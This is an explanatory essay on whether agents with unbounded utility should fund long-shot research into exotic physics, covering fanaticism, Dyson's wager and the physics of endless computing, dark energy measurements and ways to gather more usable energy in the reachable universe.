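# Unbounded utility and the incentive to research exotic physics for astronomical payoffs

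## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, government or machine, should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. Some agents always value having more of something, however much they already have. Such an agent seems to have a reason to keep funding research into exotic physics, such as computing after the last stars burn out or making new universes in a laboratory, even if the research will almost certainly fail. Success could multiply everything the agent cares about, and a large enough multiple can make up for a very small chance of success.

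In steps, the argument goes:

1. The agent's utility (its measure of how good an outcome is) has no ceiling.
2. Known physics caps how much utility the agent can ever get.
3. The agent gives some probability above zero to undiscovered physics that would lift the cap.
4. Research raises the chance that the agent finds this physics and can use it.
5. So some research is worth its cost, however unlikely success is.

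The conclusion follows from the four premises only if we add a rule for weighing the size of a prize against the chance of winning it. Much of the philosophical dispute is about that rule.

### Utility and expected utility

A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how much an agent prefers it. If an agent assigns 1 to each happy life, a world with 5,000 happy lives has a utility of 5,000. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The essay *Tiny probabilities of great value* compares a charity that saves one person for certain with one that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The second saves 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 lives in expectation, so an agent that maximizes expected utility and counts lives equally will choose it, even though it has a 99% chance of saving nobody.

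The same arithmetic applies at any scale. Suppose an agent can either keep a guaranteed 1 unit of utility or give it up for a research project that has a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of yielding 10³⁰ units and otherwise yields nothing.

- Keep the unit: 1 × 1 = 1
- Fund the research: (10⁻²⁰ × 10³⁰) + ((1 − 10⁻²⁰) × 0) = 10¹⁰

Research has ten billion times the expected utility of the alternative, and its expected utility remains higher until the chance of success drops below 1 in 10³⁰. Success is still so unlikely that an agent who had taken this gamble once a second since the Big Bang would probably never have won.

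That result depends on the shape of the utility function. Utility is unbounded if, for any outcome, there could be another that scores higher by any margin. The agent that counts happy lives has unbounded utility, since a million more lives always add a million to its score. Bounded utility has an upper limit. For example, an agent that scores n/(n + 100) for n units of some good gets 0.5 from 100 units and 0.99 from 10,000, but no quantity gets it to 1. This agent values a certain single unit at about 0.01 and a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of any outcome at less than 10⁻²⁰, so it would choose the single unit over that chance of any discovery in physics.

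The argument also depends on how fast utility grows, since utility can be unbounded and still grow slowly. If an agent's utility is the base-10 logarithm of the quantity it gets (the number of zeros, for a power of ten), then 10³⁰ units give a utility of only 30, and a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of them has an expected utility of almost zero. For that chance to have an expected utility of 1, the prize would have to be a 1 followed by 10²⁰ zeros. Unbounded utility guarantees that some prize is big enough, but not that physics could supply it, so the argument looks strongest for agents whose utility is proportional to quantity.

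Both people and machines can have such preferences. Totalism, a view in ethics, ranks outcomes by the sum of the value in all lives, and that sum has no upper limit. But unbounded utility causes a problem in the St Petersburg game. A player flips a fair coin until it lands heads and receives 2 units of utility if that takes one flip, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected utility (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8), so the total is infinite. It is still infinite if every prize is doubled, or if the player has only a one-half chance of playing, so expected utility cannot rank these offers. According to *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), many decision theorists have concluded from this that unbounded utilities are irrational, while others keep them and give up on assigning such gambles a numerical expected value. The first premise of the research argument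 is therefore in dispute regardless of the physics.

### What research can and cannot change

The fourth step uses another standard idea, the value of information, which is how much an agent's expected utility rises if it learns something before it acts. This value is zero if nothing the agent could learn would change what it does next. Suppose building a machine uses up 4 units of utility and yields 10 if the machine works, which has a 30% chance. Without a test, building has an expected utility of 0.3 × 10 − 4 = −1, so the agent declines and gets 0. With a perfect test beforehand, the agent builds only if the machine will work, and its expected utility is 0.3 × (10 − 4) = 1.8. It should therefore be willing to give up as much as 1.8 units for the test.

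Research cannot lift the cap on utility if the laws of nature impose one. Funding it can only improve the chance of finding a way past the cap, if one exists, and of learning how to use it. The probability in the worked sum is therefore the product of several smaller estimates. An agent might put the chance that cap-lifting physics exists at 10⁻⁸, the chance that this project, and no other, would find it at 10⁻⁷, and the chance of then building something with it at 10⁻⁵, which gives 10⁻²⁰ overall. Someone who rejects that total has to say which factor is wrong and by how much.

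### Fanaticism

The general principle behind the sum has an unflattering name. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, defined it with two lotteries:

- L_risky: value V with probability ε, and value 0 otherwise.
- L_safe: value v with probability 1.

**Fanaticism:** for any ε > 0 and any finite v, there is some finite V large enough that L_risky is better than L_safe.

For any sure gain and any chance, however small, some finite prize is large enough that that chance of winning it is better than the sure gain. The size of the prize may depend on both the gain and the chance. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper illustrates the view with a charity whose staff would readily admit that their project is probably physically impossible. Wilkinson's own lead example, Dyson's wager, compares saving one life for certain with research into computing in the far future.

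An agent that maximizes expected utility and has unbounded utility must accept Fanaticism about utility, because a probability ε of any prize V greater than v/ε has higher expected utility than a certain v. With v = 1 and ε = 10⁻²⁰, any prize above 10²⁰ is enough. An agent whose utility is capped at M can reject Fanaticism, because no prize is large enough once ε falls below v/M. Wilkinson, though, defines Fanaticism in terms of moral value, which is different from utility. Someone can believe that each extra happy life adds as much value as the one before, and still choose by a utility function that levels off as value grows. They can then avoid the fanatical verdict while agreeing that the bigger prize is better. Wilkinson thinks this approach has serious problems of its own.

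The case for research often needs much less than Fanaticism. Someone who ignores every chance below one in a million can still fund a project with a one in a thousand chance of a very large payoff. The argument needs the full principle only for the words "however unlikely success is" in the fifth step, and those same words make the conclusion so odd.

### Some research, most resources, or research without end

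Discussions of these cases often conflate three conclusions of very different strength: that some research is worthwhile, that an agent should devote most of its resources to it, and that the research should never end.

Suppose an agent has 100 units to spend, each worth 1 if spent in the ordinary way, and the prize for success is again 10³⁰. The first unit spent on research raises the chance of success by 10⁻²⁰, the second by 10⁻²⁵ and the third by 10⁻³⁵, because the promising ideas run out. The expected values of these units are 10¹⁰, 10⁵ and 10⁻⁵. The third is worth less than 1, so the agent spends two units on research and the other 98 in the ordinary way. It can therefore accept every step of the argument and still spend only 2% of its budget on exotic physics.

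To get from "some" to "most", the fifty-first unit of research would also have to be worth more than its ordinary use. The prize is so large that any improvement in the odds above 1 in 10³⁰ would be enough, which is why it is so easy to move from the modest claim to the strong one without noticing the difference. But the strong claim also depends on how fast research runs into diminishing returns, and the argument in steps has no premise about that.

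"Never end" is a still stronger claim, because it requires that at every date, more research is better than using what the agent already has. An agent that strictly followed this policy would never use anything it discovered, so it would get none of the good it was after. Deciding when such an agent should stop is a separate problem, and it is hardest for a machine with one fixed goal.

### The cap that known physics sets

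Heat death is the state in which no usable energy differences remain, so nothing can be built or computed. Engines, organisms and computers run on such differences, for example between a hot star and cold space, and every use reduces them. *The Expanding Universe* (Davis, 2025) described the standard model of cosmology, on which the universe will expand forever, get ever colder and end in this state of maximum entropy. The expansion will keep distant regions from ever mixing into one even gas, but Davis ruled out extracting work from the remaining unevenness forever, because even this kind of universe has a maximum-entropy state.

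The second part of the cap is a limit on how much space an agent can reach. In 1998 two teams of astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, and cosmologists call whatever drives this acceleration dark energy. Because of the acceleration, light leaving Earth today will never reach most of the galaxies now in view. The reachable universe is the region that a probe sent now at nearly the speed of light could eventually reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, put its radius at 16.5 billion light years, measured by where galaxies are today, and *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) gives 16.6 billion. Ord counts about 20 billion galaxies in this region, less than 5% of those that astronomers can observe. An agent travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter.

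The reachable region is also shrinking, by about three galaxies a year, or one part in five billion of its volume. Ord calculated that waiting 100 million years would lose about 2% of the reachable galaxies, and waiting ten billion years about 80%. After roughly 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group would be left. An agent deciding how long to do research before it acts would therefore lose very little by waiting millions of years, but most of the region by waiting many billions.

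The third part is a limit on what an agent can do with its energy. Erasing a bit means resetting a unit of memory, which may hold a 0 or a 1, to a standard state. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that each erasure must release a minimum of heat,

Q ≥ k_B T ln 2,

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. At room temperature the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and according to Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*, present-day computers use about a billion times more.

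Because the limit falls with temperature, an agent can do more computing per joule in a colder universe. Empty space is now 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. Ord expected it to cool for about 1.4 trillion years, to a minimum near 10⁻³⁰ degrees maintained by the universe's expansion. One joule is enough for at most 3 × 10²⁰ erasures at room temperature and about 10⁵³ at that minimum. Waiting for space to cool from its current temperature might therefore multiply an agent's computing by around 10³⁰, without any new laws of physics. Ord treated this as an upper bound, since hardware may not work at such temperatures, and physicists have questioned whether waiting helps.

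Ord's figures also allow a rough estimate of the whole cap. The reachable universe contains about 10⁷⁰ joules, counting mass as energy, and about 31% of that is not dark energy. If an agent could convert all of that portion and use it at the coldest temperature, it could erase roughly 3 × 10¹²² bits. That number is very large but finite, and an agent with unbounded utility would still want more.

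One weakness of the cap is that Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, not to computation itself. Reversible computers, which keep enough information to run every operation backwards, could in principle use almost no energy, although Chattopadhyay and colleagues point out that clearing their memory still takes energy.

The other doubtful point is whether dark energy stays constant, or nearly so, as the limit on reachable galaxies assumes. Cosmologists are now arguing about this, because the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which is mapping almost 50 million galaxies, has produced signs that dark energy is weakening. *Thermodynamic Parameterizations of Dark Energy in Light of DESI DR2 BAO* (2026) puts the first-year signal at between 2.5 and 3.9 standard deviations, depending on which set of supernovae is combined with the DESI data, and describes the signal as more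 pronounced in the 2025 data. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, reports that Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, is very convinced of the result, while the Cambridge cosmologist George Efstathiou is confident that the team has misinterpreted its data.

Weaker dark energy would not necessarily help the agent. Ord noted that the number of reachable galaxies stays finite if the expansion keeps accelerating at all. In one model in *Evolving dark energy after DESI* (2026), the data favour a future in which the universe stops expanding and collapses, which could leave the agent with less time than heat death would. The limit on distance disappears only if the acceleration ends for good and the expansion continues, and even then Ord suspected that most matter would decay before anyone arrived to use it. Still, an agent that gives some probability to a different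 cosmic future is not just engaging in wishful thinking.

### Which step each case tests

| Case | Step it tests |
|---|---|
| Computing after the stars die | Whether physics that allows endless computing deserves any real probability (step 3), and whether a tiny chance of it can outweigh a life saved for certain (step 5) |
| New sources of energy | Where the cap on utility lies, and how much an agent could gain without any new laws (step 2) |
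| Universes made in a laboratory | Whether an agent can use a success it will lose all contact with (step 4) |
| Trades toward ever smaller chances | Whether a large enough prize makes up for any loss of probability (step 5) |
| A discovery too valuable to believe | How much probability a claim deserves when its payoff is enormous (step 3) |
| A search for ever stranger projects | Whether utility without a ceiling still lets an agent rank its options once infinite payoffs come in (steps 1 and 5) |
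| A maximizer with one fixed goal | Whether "some research is worth its cost" turns into research without end (step 5) |

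## Paying for research into computing after the stars die

In Wilkinson's example of a long shot, a donor has $2,000 to give to one of two charities. One gives out bednets in countries where malaria is common, and another $2,000 would certainly allow it to prevent one death. The other does speculative research into computing with positronium, an electron bound to its antiparticle, the positron. In a laboratory the two destroy each other in less than a millionth of a second, but positronium may be common in the very distant future. If minds could run on it, happy lives might continue long after the last stars had gone out.

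Wilkinson called the choice Dyson's wager after the physicist Freeman Dyson, who proposed positronium as a material for computers in a 1981 lecture. In the example, the donation has a tiny chance of making the research succeed when it would otherwise have failed. Success would create infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson lets the chance be as low as 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, where 10¹⁰⁰ is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

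Expected value theory does the same sum as expected utility, but with moral value itself:

- Bednets: 1 × 1 life = 1 life
- Positronium research: 10⁻¹⁰⁰ × infinitely many lives = infinitely many lives

Funding the research would still rank higher if the bednets saved a billion people. The payoff doesn't have to be infinite either, since at these odds a chance of saving more than 10¹⁰⁰ lives ranks above saving one life for certain. Wilkinson admits that this goes against his own intuition, but he defends the underlying principle with arguments that do not assume expected value theory.

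The verdict also requires a theory on which value has no upper limit. Totalism meets this condition, and so does prioritarianism, which gives more weight to benefits to the worse off. Averageism, which ranks outcomes by how well off people are on average, need not favour the research as described, because extra lives may leave the average unchanged. But Wilkinson can adapt the argument to averageism by making the payoff a single blissful life of infinite length. A donor can avoid the verdict only by holding that no outcome can be worth more than some fixed amount, however many lives it contains and however long they last.

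None of this shows whether endless computing is a real possibility. The wager relies on physics for that premise, mostly on a paper that Dyson wrote two years before the positronium lecture.

### Why a colder mind gets more out of a joule

In *Time Without End*, Dyson (1979) asked whether life could survive forever in a universe that keeps expanding and cooling. He assumed that the laws of physics never change, that we already know the relevant ones, and that protons never decay. He also assumed that consciousness depends on structure and not on any particular material, so life could move into new bodies as its surroundings got colder.

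The rest follows from what Dyson called the biological scaling hypothesis. He supposed that a creature could be copied, quantum state by quantum state, with every energy reduced to a tenth, and that the copy would be alive in surroundings at a tenth of the temperature. It would have the same experiences, ten times more slowly. Quantum mechanics makes this plausible, because the rate of a process depends on the energies involved. Dyson acknowledged that no experiment could test the hypothesis.

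If the hypothesis is right, the time a creature experiences is not clock time. It is

u(t) = f ∫ θ(t′) dt′,

where θ is the creature's temperature and f is a constant, 1/(300 kelvin-seconds). Dyson chose f so that a person, at about 300 K, has one moment of consciousness per second. The same mind at 3 K would have one every 100 seconds.

Each moment also produces some entropy, which the creature must get rid of as heat. Dyson measured it in bits and wrote it as Q. A human being gives off about 200 watts at 300 K, which makes Q about 10²³ bits per moment, and for the human species as a whole he put it at 10³³. As with Landauer's limit, the energy cost of a bit is proportional to temperature, so one moment costs about kQθ, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Moments pass at the rate fθ, and the power a creature needs is the product of the two:

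m = k f Q θ²

A mind that cools from 300 K to 3 K thinks 100 times more slowly but uses 10,000 times less power, so each thought takes a hundredth as much energy. If it could keep cooling forever at the right pace, it could have infinitely many thoughts using a finite amount of energy.

### Why it has to sleep

The difficulty is waste heat. In empty space a creature can lose heat only by radiating it, and Dyson proved that a radiator containing N electrons can emit no more than a certain power, which falls with the cube of its temperature. The heat the creature makes falls only with the square. Cooling by a factor of ten therefore cuts its heat by 100 and its ability to shed heat by 1,000. Below a temperature of about

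θ_min = (Q/N) × 10⁻¹² K,

it makes heat faster than it can lose it. For the human species, using the electrons in the Earth's biosphere, that works out at 10⁻²¹ K. This is extremely cold, but any minimum temperature implies a minimum power, and at a minimum power a finite store of energy runs out.

Dyson's solution was hibernation. The creature is awake for only a fraction g of the time, while its radiator goes on shedding heat around the clock. Its experienced time and its total energy use become

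u = f ∫ gθ dt and E = k f Q ∫ gθ² dt.

If g and θ both shrink in proportion to t^−α as the universe ages, the first integrand falls as t^−2α and the second as t^−3α. The integral of t^−p over unlimited time is infinite if p is 1 or less, and finite if p is more than 1. So for any α between 1/3 and 1/2, the first integral is infinite and the second is finite, which allows endless thought on finite energy. Dyson used 3/8 as his example.

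With that choice, when the universe is 100 million times its present age, the creature's temperature is 0.3 K and it is awake a thousandth of the time. While awake, it thinks a thousand times more slowly than now, so it has a million times fewer thoughts per year, and each uses a thousandth as much energy. Its total number of thoughts still grows in proportion to the fourth root of time, so the total doubles each time the universe becomes 16 times older.

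Dyson calculated that a society as complex as present-day humanity could live forever on only 6 × 10³⁰ joules, which he described as about eight hours of the Sun's output. At the Sun's measured brightness, it is closer to four and a half hours. The energy in a galaxy could support a society 10²⁴ times more complex.

An immortal mind with a finite memory would eventually have to erase old memories to store new ones, and Dyson thought such immortality hardly worth having. The number of atoms available limits digital memory, so he suggested analogue memory, such as the angle between two stars, which an observer could measure to more and more digits as the stars moved apart. Its capacity would grow with the logarithm of time, extremely slowly but without limit.

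### What the accelerating expansion did to the scheme

Dyson's creature can keep cooling only if its surroundings do. In the open universe of his paper, they cool toward absolute zero. After 1998, the evidence pointed instead to a universe with a cosmological constant, the simplest kind of dark energy, whose density never changes. In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, Krauss and Starkman (2000) worked out what that would mean for life.

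In such a universe every observer has a horizon, a distance from beyond which no new signal can ever arrive, and quantum theory predicts that the space inside it contains faint radiation at a fixed temperature. That temperature, near 10⁻³⁰ K, is the minimum Ord used to estimate the cap on computing. A mind could get colder than this only by running a refrigerator, which uses energy. It also couldn't live off the radiation, because keeping something cold enough for the radiation to warm takes more energy than the warming gives back. The energy needed for each thought therefore stops falling. Hibernation doesn't reduce it further, because it only makes thoughts less frequent.

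The number of thoughts available is then finite. Ord's figures gave roughly 3 × 10¹²² bit erasures for the whole reachable universe. At Dyson's 10²³ bits per second of human experience, that is about 10⁹⁰ human lifetimes of 80 years. At odds of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, a prize of 10⁹⁰ lives is worth one ten-billionth of a life, so the bednets are a far better choice. They would still be better if engineers could build a mind that used a million times fewer bits. At Wilkinson's longest odds, the wager therefore depends on some way around the horizon. Waiting for space to cool would only multiply the number of lives by a finite factor, which this estimate already includes.

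Krauss and Starkman went on to argue that endless life would be impossible in any expanding universe, even without a cosmological constant. Some of their objections are about hardware. A hibernating creature needs an alarm clock to wake it, and the clock gives off heat, so it has a minimum temperature too. Any clock made from a finite amount of matter will also break eventually, and the creature can't repair it while asleep. As the universe thins out, the creature also loses thermal contact with it. Dyson's formula for shedding heat fails once the radiation's wavelength is much longer than the radiator.

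Krauss and Starkman argue more generally that a civilization with finite matter cannot keep learning forever, even with reversible computers. Its memory is finite, so it must erase something old to learn anything new. Each erasure leaves the system in a lower energy state, and a finite system has only a finite number of such states. Eventually the civilization can only rearrange the data it already has, which Krauss and Starkman do not count as life.

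### Dyson's reply

In *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, Dyson (2001) wrote that he was happy to be contradicted because it was more fun than being ignored. After two years of arguing by e-mail, he had come to think that each side was right about a different kind of life.

Dyson accepted the argument for digital life, meaning anything that stores information in separate states, as computers do with zeros and ones. Such a device has a fixed energy gap between its lowest state and the next one up. Once the temperature is far below this gap, the device can no longer change state. It may still hold information but cannot process it, so by Dyson's definition it is dead.

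Analogue life might escape this limit. Dyson's example was the creature in Fred Hoyle's novel *The Black Cloud*, a mass of dust grains in space that hold together and communicate by electric and magnetic forces. As the cloud cools, it spreads out. The number of quantum states available to each grain grows with the 3/2 power of the cloud's size, so there is no fixed energy gap for the temperature to fall below. The cloud can also keep enlarging its memory without adding grains.

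Dyson's reply is a good answer to the argument about energy gaps, at least if something like the cloud could think, which nobody knows, but it does not solve the problem of the horizon. In a universe with a cosmological constant, the cloud would stop cooling at around 10⁻³⁰ K, like everything else, and could not keep spreading once it was as large as the horizon. The reply therefore allows endless life only if the universe keeps getting colder, which depends on what dark energy will do.

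### The rival scheme for a collapsing universe

Dyson had no hope for a universe that stops expanding and collapses, and wrote that the thought of it gave him claustrophobia. Such a universe heats up as it shrinks, and by his formulas a creature that stayed about as warm as its surroundings would need infinite energy for a finite number of thoughts. He noted only that its inhabitants would have about ten billion years to look for a way to burst it open.

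The physicist Frank Tipler thought collapse was the better prospect. His scheme, which he developed into a theory of what he called the Omega Point in *The Physics of Immortality*, accepts that life would need infinite energy and looks for a source. A collapsing universe can shrink faster along one axis than another. Radiation would then get hotter along that axis, and life could run engines on the temperature difference. The available energy would grow without limit as the end approached, and thought would speed up with it, so an infinite number of thoughts would fit into the finite time remaining.

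Tipler's scheme would require life to spread through the entire universe before the collapse and then steer it so that no region lost touch with the others. The universe would also have to collapse, and the evidence went against this. By 2000 Krauss and Starkman could describe the case for endless expansion as overwhelming. The discovery that expansion was speeding up damaged both schemes, Dyson's because space would stop cooling and Tipler's because it would never contract.

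### Is dark energy constant?

Both verdicts rest on the assumption that the density of dark energy stays constant. In *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*, Freese and Kinney (2002) asked what would happen if it changed. Physicists use w for the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density. The density is constant if w is exactly −1, but if w is greater than −1, the density falls as space expands, the horizon grows, and the horizon's radiation cools.

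Dyson's scheme needs surroundings that cool faster than t^−1/3. Freese and Kinney found that for any constant w above −1, the horizon's temperature falls as 1/t, which is easily fast enough. They also answered the argument that a finite system must run out of lower energy states, proposing that new, lower states become available as the horizon grows. They called this speculative and conceded that it was unclear whether such a system still counts as finite. Memory remains a problem on their account, because accelerating expansion carries away the material needed to build more. They concluded that life might go on forever, but that no individual could.

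This was a theoretical exercise in 2002, but it now bears on real data. DESI uses a preferred spacing between galaxies, left by sound waves in the early universe, as a ruler. The ruler's apparent size at different distances shows how fast space was expanding at different times. To estimate w, cosmologists usually combine this with data from the cosmic microwave background (radiation left over from the Big Bang) and type Ia supernovae (exploding stars of nearly uniform brightness).

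In March 2025, *DESI DR2 Results II* presented measurements from more than 14 million galaxies and quasars. According to *Probing dynamical dark energy with late-time data* (2026), combining these with only the microwave background favoured changing dark energy over a constant by 3.1 standard deviations. Adding supernovae as well gave 2.8, 3.8 or 4.2, depending on which of three catalogues the analysts used. Physicists normally require 5 standard deviations before claiming a discovery.

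The highest of these numbers, which came from the Dark Energy Survey's supernovae, has since fallen. With a recalibrated version of that catalogue, *Study of dynamical dark energy using DESI DR2 BAO* (2026) found a preference of only about 3 standard deviations. *SPT-3G D1* (2026), which used South Pole Telescope data, also found less than 3 for two of the three supernova catalogues. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (Adame, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026) then added a new measurement of the expansion at great distances, from the marks that hydrogen gas leaves in the light of quasars. It reported 2.7 standard deviations when combined with the microwave background, and 3.2 with supernovae as well.

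Most of the doubt concerns the supernovae. In *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, leaving the nearest ones out of a fit to the first-year data made the preference for changing dark energy much weaker. *A precise test of the ΛCDM cosmology with baryon acoustic oscillations* (2026) makes a similar point, that small differences between catalogues can look like evidence of such change.

Other results keep the question open. Lea (2026), in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*, reported on a larger supernova catalogue that also suggests dark energy is changing. Wong (2026), in *TDCOSMO 2026*, used quasars whose light is bent by the gravity of intervening galaxies and reaches Earth by several routes. Combined with DESI and supernova data, these measurements disfavour a cosmological constant by 2.3 to 2.5 standard deviations, with a present value of w around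 −0.85 to −0.88. This evidence is only partly new because it includes the disputed data. DESI finished its planned five-year survey in April 2026, according to Lee (2026), in *The Largest 3D Map of the Universe Is Shaking Cosmology*, and cosmologists will spend months or years analysing the full data set.

The data favor fading dark energy by about 3 standard deviations, but with a known weak point, so the evidence is serious but not yet reliable. Even a firm discovery that dark energy is fading would not settle whether Dyson's scheme could work, because that depends heavily on where the fading ends.

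| What dark energy does in the long run | What it means for endless computing |
|---|---|
| Stays exactly constant (w = −1) | The horizon's temperature never falls, so finite energy buys a finite number of thoughts |
| Keeps thinning out, with w constant and above −1 | The horizon cools fast enough for Dyson's scheme, according to Freese and Kinney |
| Thins out more and more slowly, as some fading energy fields would | Possible for fields that fade quickly enough, impossible for the rest |
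| Fades, but levels off at a smaller constant | The minimum temperature comes back at a lower value, and the number of thoughts is finite again |
| Falls below zero, so that the universe collapses | Time runs out, and only something like Tipler's scheme is left |

Dyson's scheme requires dark energy to approach exactly zero, without stopping above it or going below it. This condition is demanding, which fits the conclusion of *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) that life cannot last forever in most of the competing models. But telescopes cannot rule the condition out. If w were −0.999999, the horizon would still cool as 1/t, and no foreseeable survey could distinguish that universe from one with a true cosmological constant. Surveys also observe only the past, while the scheme depends on an infinite future.

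### A chance that never reaches zero

In 1979, Dyson tentatively concluded that life might last forever. By 2000, the best evidence favoured a universe in which his scheme fails, and it could work only with both a different kind of dark energy and a different kind of mind. Wilkinson cites unpublished work by Anders Sandberg, who argued that neither Dyson's scheme nor Tipler's is likely to work in our universe, but he replies that a bare possibility is enough.

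He is right about the arithmetic if the prize is infinite. Infinity multiplied by 10⁻¹⁰ is the same as infinity multiplied by 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so nothing DESI finds could change the donor's choice unless it reduced the probability to zero. This is awkward for the wager because measurements like DESI's are the most relevant anyone can make.

If the prize is finite, evidence about the physics matters again. If dark energy made the right kind of universe a thousand times less likely, the prize would have to be a thousand times bigger to compensate. The donor would also have to consider what $2,000 can change today. Dyson estimated that the longest-lived stars will take about 10¹⁴ years to burn out and cool, and Krauss and Starkman thought creatures like us could have enough energy for more than 10⁵⁰ years. Later researchers will have plenty of time to study positronium with better tools, so the chance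 that this donation makes the difference must be far smaller than the chance that the physics works.

Wilkinson's example also stipulates that bednets save one life and do nothing else, and expected value theory ranks the research higher only because of this. In reality, a child who survives malaria might grow up to make the crucial discovery about positronium. Since the chance of that is also above zero, both donations have infinite expected value, and the theory cannot rank them, just as it could not rank the St Petersburg offers.

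A donor who accepts that stipulation and still wants to buy the bednets will find little in cosmology to justify that choice. Physicists have made the scheme look much less likely to work than it did in 1979, but they cannot show that it is impossible. The donor has to reject either the claim that the prize has unlimited value or the rule that a large enough prize makes up for any odds, however low.

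## Finding more usable energy in the universe we can reach

An agent can gain enormously from research without living forever or discovering new laws of physics, because it is far below the cap set by known physics. Humanity uses about 12 trillion watts. Ord estimates that a civilization that captured all the starlight in the reachable universe would have 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, over 10³³ times as much. Projects that would narrow this gap have finite payoffs, but they mostly need better engineering, so they may be far more likely to succeed than Dyson's scheme.

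### Waiting for a colder universe

The proposal with the largest payoff began as an answer to Fermi's paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens when the universe has had so long to produce them. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) suggested in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that early civilizations spread out, took control of as much matter as they could, and shut down until the universe is cold enough for computing to take little energy. This is called the "aestivation hypothesis", after the word for sleeping through a hot season.

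The calculation, which Ord later used, applies Landauer's limit to show that a joule can erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits once space has cooled to its minimum temperature as it can today. The mass-energy of the Earth alone could then power more computing than the mass-energy of the whole observable universe could today.

But a working computer warms itself. Sandberg and colleagues calculated that a civilization 160 million light years in radius, running on one watt, would stay at 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ K, which is 10¹⁹ times the minimum temperature. To get close to the minimum, it would have to pause for about 10¹⁷ years after every erasure. They thought 10⁻⁸ K was more realistic, because below that temperature errors come mainly from quantum tunnelling, which further cooling does not reduce. At 10⁻⁸ K, however, the civilization would need more than 10⁴⁴ years to use up its fuel. If protons decay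 after 10³³ years, it would have to burn the fuel faster and run hotter.

Dividing 2.7 K by each working temperature gives the gain over computing at the temperature of space today:

| Working temperature | What sets it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K | The horizon's radiation | 10³⁰ |
| 10⁻⁸ K | The point where cooling stops reducing errors | 270 million |
| 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ K | Waste heat, if the fuel must last only until protons decay | 360,000 |

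The famous figure of 10³⁰ is therefore a theoretical limit, and a plausible gain is many orders of magnitude smaller, though still huge.

### Is there any reason to wait?

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argued that civilizations have no reason to sleep now. Erasing a bit moves entropy out of a computer's memory and into something else. Sandberg and colleagues had assumed that this something else must be the background radiation that fills space, and the cost then does depend on how cold space is. But any system that is not yet in equilibrium can also take in entropy. Its remaining capacity is its negentropy, the difference between its actual entropy S and the most it could have with the same energy, S_max. The number of bits it can erase is

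N = (S_max − S) / (k_B ln 2).

The temperature of space does not appear in this formula. Take two equal blocks of metal at 400 K and 100 K, each needing 1,000 joules to warm by one degree. An engine running between them can power a device that pumps entropy out of the memory and into the colder block. When both blocks reach 250 K, the device will have erased about 5 × 10²⁵ bits, and it would erase the same number if the engine ran a trillion years later.

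Waiting does help once these differences are gone. Suppose the civilization controls all the matter it can reach and has let that matter settle to one temperature. The only contrast left is between the matter and the cooling space around it. For matter with heat capacity C, Bennett and colleagues derived

N = (C / k_B ln 2) × (r − 1 − ln r),

where r is the temperature of the matter divided by that of space. With matter at 300 K and space at 3 K, r is 100 and the bracket comes to about 94. If the civilization waits until space is at 0.003 K, the bracket comes to almost 100,000, so patience earns it about a thousand times more erasures.

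Bennett and colleagues are right that aliens need not sleep until the universe cools. A civilization can use today's temperature differences immediately, keep the waste heat in matter it controls, and still benefit from the cold later. It should avoid letting heat escape into open space, as every star now does, and this is a reason to take control of matter early.

The far future still matters in their model, though, because an agent that wants as much computing as possible does nearly all of it when space is cold. They doubted that this would hold in a more realistic model, partly because matter exchanges heat with space more and more slowly as the radiation thins out. Either way, the extra computing that cold space allows gives an agent no reason to stay idle now.

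### Bringing stars home, or going to them

Besides using cooling to get more out of each joule, an agent could try to keep more energy within reach. In *Life Versus Dark Energy*, Hooper (2018) proposed bringing in stars from beyond our Local Group before the expansion of space puts them out of reach. A civilization would spread outward, surround stars with structures that collect their light (Dyson spheres), and use that energy to push the stars toward the Local Group, where gravity would hold them.

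If all of a star's light went into its motion, its speed after a time t would be

v = √(2Lt / M),

where L is its power output and M its mass. The Sun would reach 1.2% of the speed of light in a billion years. Stars much heavier than the Sun burn out before they arrive, and very light ones are too dim to outrun the expansion, so the best targets have between 0.2 and 1 times the Sun's mass. With a top speed of a tenth of the speed of light, the civilization could collect stars from as far as 210 million light years away. Hooper estimated that 30 billion years from now, it would have several thousand times as much starlight as if it had stayed at home.

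This assumes perfect efficiency, and Hooper left the advanced civilization to work out how to achieve it. The simplest known design, which uses mirrors to send the star's light out in one direction, would accelerate the Sun to only 0.007% of the speed of light in a billion years.

Loeb (2018), in *Securing Fuel for Our Frigid Cosmic Future*, objected that nobody knows how to move stars and that Sun-like ones last only about ten billion years. Gravity has already gathered stars into galaxy clusters. A large cluster holds the equivalent of a thousand Milky Ways, and its smallest stars will shine for up to ten trillion years. The nearest cluster, Virgo, is about 50 million light years away, so a ship moving at 1% of the speed of light would arrive in five billion years, long before the expansion of the universe put it out of reach. Since the Local Group has only two large galaxies, the move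 would multiply the available stars by a few hundred. That is less than Hooper's figure, but the agent would have to move only itself rather than the stars.

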